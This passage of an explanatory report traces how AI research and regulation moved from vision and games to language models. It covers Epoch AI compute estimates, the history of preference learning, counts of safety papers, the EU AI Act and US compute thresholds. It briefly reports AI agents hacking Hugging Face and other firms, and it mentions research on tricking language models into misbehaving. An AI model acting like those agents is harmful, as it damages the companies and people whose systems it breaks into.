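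Citing a clarification by McCandlish, backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the limit of 10^26 FLOP includes the later stages of training. Another user replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

The Claude models in Epoch AI's list are all older than this, and their training compute estimates are all below 10^26 FLOP. The highest is 3.3 × 10^25, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In March 2025, Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that this model was not in the 10^26 class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, in a message that Willison (2025) reproduced. No Claude model holds a record in the list, so lower figures for Claude would not change the sequence of records.

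Anthropic's statement matters more for the estimates that Epoch AI's staff make by comparing benchmark scores. A developer with more efficient training methods reaches the same score with less compute, so these estimates come out too high. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, which would make the error larger for Claude than for their models. The bias could also affect any other developer whose methods have improved faster than those of the models used for comparison, and it would grow as methods improve.

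Even a large error of this kind would not make a vision or games model the largest training run. The largest model in the list with neither a Language nor a Multimodal label is Meta's Movie Gen Video, at 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the estimate for Grok 4 would have to be about 300 times too high for the two models to have used equal compute. The ranking is a weaker guide than it once was to which models are most capable, since the Claude models that McCandlish described advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than a third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3.

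## Did safety research and regulation follow the shift?

Epoch AI's data do not cover safety research or regulation, so any link to the shift has to come from comparing dates with other records. One important safety method moved from games to language in 2019, at about the same time as the models. Safety research as a whole grew most sharply after 2023, and the EU added rules for general-purpose models to a law it had first organised by how AI is used. These later changes fit the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 better than the dates when language took the lead in number of models (2017 or 2018) and in training compute (2020).

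### A method that moved from Atari to chatbots

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, set out an agenda for research on AI accidents. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster, cover up a mess instead of removing it, or put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out new techniques. Many of the proposed experiments used agents in small simulated worlds or Atari games. One of the paper's five problems was how to train a system when people can check only a small part of what it does.

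Christiano, Leike and colleagues tested an answer in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two clips of an agent's behavior, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If clips A and B have scores R(A) and R(B), the model's predicted chance that the person prefers A is:

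P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If clip A scores one point higher than clip B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is about 73%. The agent trains to earn high scores from the reward model, and the person judges new clips as the agent's behavior changes. The researchers tried this on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks, with human feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

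Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and people chose the best of four passages instead of the better of two clips. About 5,000 choices were enough to change the model's writing style. Summarising was harder, and after 60,000 choices the models mostly copied whole sentences from the original text.

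In 2022, OpenAI used the method on GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way later that year.

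The move to text in September 2019 came after language models had become the most numerous and eight months before GPT-3. Ziegler and colleagues gave a different reason, that people often express complex information about their values in language. The available models probably mattered too, since they could use GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that February. Paul Christiano is an author of all four papers, so they cover only one research programme, and other safety methods may have moved at other times.

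### What do safety papers study?

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides the most detailed recent count, covering 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass confirmed the safety and ethics papers and recorded their topics. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). It grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580.

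The topics of safety papers also changed. In 2020, 56% covered interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, or related work on understanding models. By 2025 this had fallen to 33%. Work on attacking models to find their weaknesses, and on defending, testing or constraining them, rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, fell from 18% to less than 1%. Silva connects these changes to the spread of chat models. The 2020 percentages are unstable, though, because there were only 34 papers that year, and 18% is just six of them.

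This is only indirect evidence of a move from vision and games to language, because Silva sorted the papers by topic, not by the kind of model they study. The definition of safety also favors language, because it includes papers on tricking language models into misbehaving but puts papers on tricking image classifiers under reliability. Researchers had been studying how to trick image classifiers since about 2013, so a broader definition would show more safety work on vision in the early years. The definition affects the count so much that, of 1,882 papers Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety in an earlier study, Silva's method classed only 27% as safety and another 31% as reliability.

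Other counts also find growth, but of different sizes. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that safety made up about 12% of research on generative AI at leading conferences in 2025, up from 9% in 2022. The number of safety papers more than tripled, from about 600 to over 2,000, mostly because generative AI research as a whole grew. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that the number of safety publications per year had been growing since 2016, and attributes this partly to the spread of deep learning. The growth therefore began before ChatGPT, though ChatGPT may have accelerated it.

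Companies appear to give safety a larger share of their published work than universities do. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, splitting credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Safety and reliability made up 20% of the corporate papers (255 of 1,272) and 14% of the academic ones (438 of 3,140). The corporate work concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and testing. The study excluded vision and game-playing research, so it cannot show whether safety researchers came from those fields.

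### From uses to models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), the first draft of the AI Act, regulated AI by what people use it for. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the draft barred police from identifying people in public by their faces or other physical features in real time, with some exceptions. It also listed high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets into a school or gets a job. Under this approach, a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk whether it runs on a large language model or a simple formula. The draft had no clear place for a model with no particular purpose. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, but the draft did not mention general-purpose AI, according to Lee and Chaudhry in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

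The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, keeps the rules on uses and adds a chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Their developers must document how they made the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Every model above that threshold in Epoch AI's list has a Language or Multimodal label, and GPT-4 was the first.

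These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could only begin enforcing them a year later, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office still tries informal talks with developers first. After AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms, formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies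 as probes loom* (2026).

Most of the rules on high-risk uses do not apply yet, because an amendment in July 2026 moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EU can therefore enforce its rules on general-purpose models 16 months before those on most high-risk uses. The Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, so the earlier date for general-purpose models is weak evidence of the EU's priorities.

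### Which models count as general-purpose?

The Act's definition does not give developers a simple way to check whether it covers their model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a test. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. Epoch AI uses the same compute threshold for large-scale models.

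The European Commission chose compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Commission raised it after concluding that several of the smaller models it had used as examples came from non-commercial research groups and were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

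The Commission justifies the condition on outputs by arguing that generating language gives a model a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output, because the model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Models that generate images or video usually have a narrower range of abilities, but they can still produce a great variety of content.

The test can be applied to models in Epoch AI's list, though only as an exercise, since many of them came out before the Act existed and some never went on sale in Europe:

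| Model | Domain | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23 FLOP? | Has a listed output? | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Language | 3.1 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes, text | Yes |
| Meena | Language | 1.1 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes, text | Yes |
| DALL·E 2 | Image generation | 3.4 × 10^23 | Yes | Yes, images from text | Yes |
| Stable Diffusion | Image generation | 5.0 × 10^22 | No | Yes, images from text | No |
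| AlphaStar | Games | 1.1 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| ViT-22B | Vision | 1.9 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| ESM3 | Biology | 1.1 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| ViT-G/14 | Vision | 5.8 × 10^22 | No | No | No |

Meena and AlphaStar have the same estimated compute, but only Meena, a chatbot, meets the test. Both are close enough to the threshold that a small error in the estimate could put them below it, but AlphaStar would fail at any level of compute because it only plays StarCraft II. The guidelines give nearly the same example of a model trained only to play chess or video games, which is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP.

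The condition on outputs excludes few of the models in Epoch AI's list that exceed the compute threshold, because almost all models that large worked with language by the time the Commission wrote its test. About 125 of the 443 models used more than 10^23 FLOP, and all but seven of those have a Language or Multimodal label. Of the seven, DALL·E 2, Parti and Movie Gen Video meet the test because they generate images or video from text. The condition excludes the other four, which are AlphaStar, ViT-22B and the protein models ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM.

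The test is also only a presumption. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

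The Commission also had to decide what counts as training, the same issue that led Epoch AI to change its figure for AlphaGo Zero. Developers count only the operations that directly update the parameters for the 10^23 test, but for the 10^25 threshold they also count those used to generate non-public training data. If self-play games count as generated data, the 10^23 rule would give roughly Epoch AI's current figure for AlphaGo Zero, and the 10^25 rule roughly its old one.

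### A lower threshold for biology in the United States

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, also used compute thresholds, but it singled out biology. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The concern was that a fairly small model of this kind might help someone design a dangerous pathogen.

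President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, no model released before then had passed the general threshold, and Grok 3 was the first to do so, four weeks later. Two models had passed the lower threshold for biology models by the time of the revocation. They were xTrimoPGLM, from Tsinghua University and the company BioMap in China, at 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the American ESM3, at 1.1 × 10^24. The general threshold may still have had an effect, because companies may have had to report larger models that were still in training. But the order gave biology its own threshold when the field had few notable models and none near the frontier in compute.

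### Did attention follow the models or ChatGPT?

Researchers and lawmakers may have turned to language because the largest models were language models. The history of preference learning partly supports this explanation, since OpenAI's safety researchers worked with the language models their own company was building. The EU's timing fits it less well. When the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, language models had been the most numerous for at least three years and GPT-3 had been out for eleven months, but the proposal had no rules for models of that kind.

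The other explanation is that people responded to ChatGPT's popularity and to how many things such models could do. Lee and Chaudhry credit ChatGPT, which reportedly reached 100 million users in two months, with bringing general-purpose AI to public notice. The rise in safety papers in 2024 would also fit this explanation, because papers take months to write and get accepted. But GPT-4 came out during the same period, so the timing alone cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's popularity from the effect of a more capable model.

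The EU was considering rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. In November 2021, a year before the release, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, circulated a draft of the AI Act with an article on general-purpose systems. The article would have left their developers mostly outside the law. Over the following year the Council moved toward giving these developers duties, and it adopted its position on 6 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release and too soon for the chatbot to have shaped it much. The Council's definition covered systems for image and speech recognition, video generation and translation, among other things, so its concern was versatility rather than language in particular.

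ChatGPT probably had more effect on how strict the rules became. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", large models that others adapt to many purposes. The final agreement that December included the 10^25 compute threshold. The Council's 2022 position had been much weaker and had no such threshold, though the EU might have reached similar rules without ChatGPT.

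The EU kept working on rules for vision as language models took over. In a compromise text of 2021, the Council of the EU was still refining its definitions of biometrics and the limits on identifying people in public. SpringLex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024) reproduces the final list of high-risk uses, which begins with biometrics, including remote identification. Since August 2026, separate transparency rules have covered tools that read people's emotions or sort them by physical features, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

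Vision-only models had by then become rare in Epoch AI's data, but police and companies can use face recognition without a new or large model, and wrongly identifying someone does the same harm however few vision models researchers now build. The rules on biometrics, like the American threshold for biology, reflect the harm that lawmakers feared rather than the domain's share of models or compute.
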